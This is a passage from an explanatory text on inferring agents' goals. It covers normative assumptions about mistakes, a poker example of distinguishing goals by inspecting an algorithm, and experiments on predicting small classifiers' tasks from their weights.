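Requiring rewards to depend only on outcomes, as in MEG's usual applications, also helps. This excludes the greedy pair, whose reward depends on the action, but not the reversed pair.

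When we judge what people want, we also rely on assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Most of us agree that paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is a bias, and that paying more because it tastes better is not. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that we can't get them from observation alone. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and we have to assume that those answers usually report preferences.

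Inspecting a system's internals can distinguish between goals that produce the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call (match his bet) instead of folding. If she wants his money, her algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, it might estimate that chance from his confident behaviour and call if it is below a half. Both algorithms lead her to call in this hand, but reading the code reveals which goal she has.

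This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. In a neural network nobody has labelled the variables, so researchers first have to establish what the activations represent. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be read from a network's internals, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and could not predict a classifier's task from its weights better than chance. But Atkinson's classifier of string patterns needed far more than 1,000 example networks to become accurate, so their failure is weak evidence that the weights contain no information about the task.
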